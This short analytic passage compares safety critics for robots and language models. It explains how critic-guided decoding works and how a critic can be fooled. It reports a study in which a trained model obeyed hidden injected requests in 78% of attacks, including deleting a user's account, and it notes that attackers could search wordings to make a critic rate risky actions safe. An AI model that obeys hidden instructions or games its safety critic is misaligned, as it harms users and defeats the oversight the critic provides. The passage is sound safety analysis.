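Language models have a much larger action space than robots. A robot arm's command may be seven numbers, and nearby commands usually have similar effects. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, and adding "not" can reverse a string's meaning. Projection therefore has no obvious equivalent for text. When ReGuard generates advice, it adds the critic's score for each possible next token to the language model's score, which favours text that is safer but still fluent. InferenceGuard samples whole blocks of tokens and chooses among them, so it can select a block that the critic wrongly rates as safe. The same can happen when a robot's shield takes the action rated least risky out of 100 candidates.

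Adversarial inputs are the largest difference. Nguyen and colleagues could train against the worst push of up to 50 newtons, but there is no comparable limit on what a person can write in a prompt or hide on a web page. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, to future work. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* describes a model that was trained to resist malicious instructions but still obeyed hidden requests in 78% of attacks. The requests contained none of the wording it had learned to treat as dangerous. One asked it to delete a user's account, which the model without this training refused to do. That defence was not a safety critic, but a critic trained on a fixed set of attacks could also learn to rely on wording, and an attacker could deliberately try many wordings to find one that makes the critic rate a risky action as safe.
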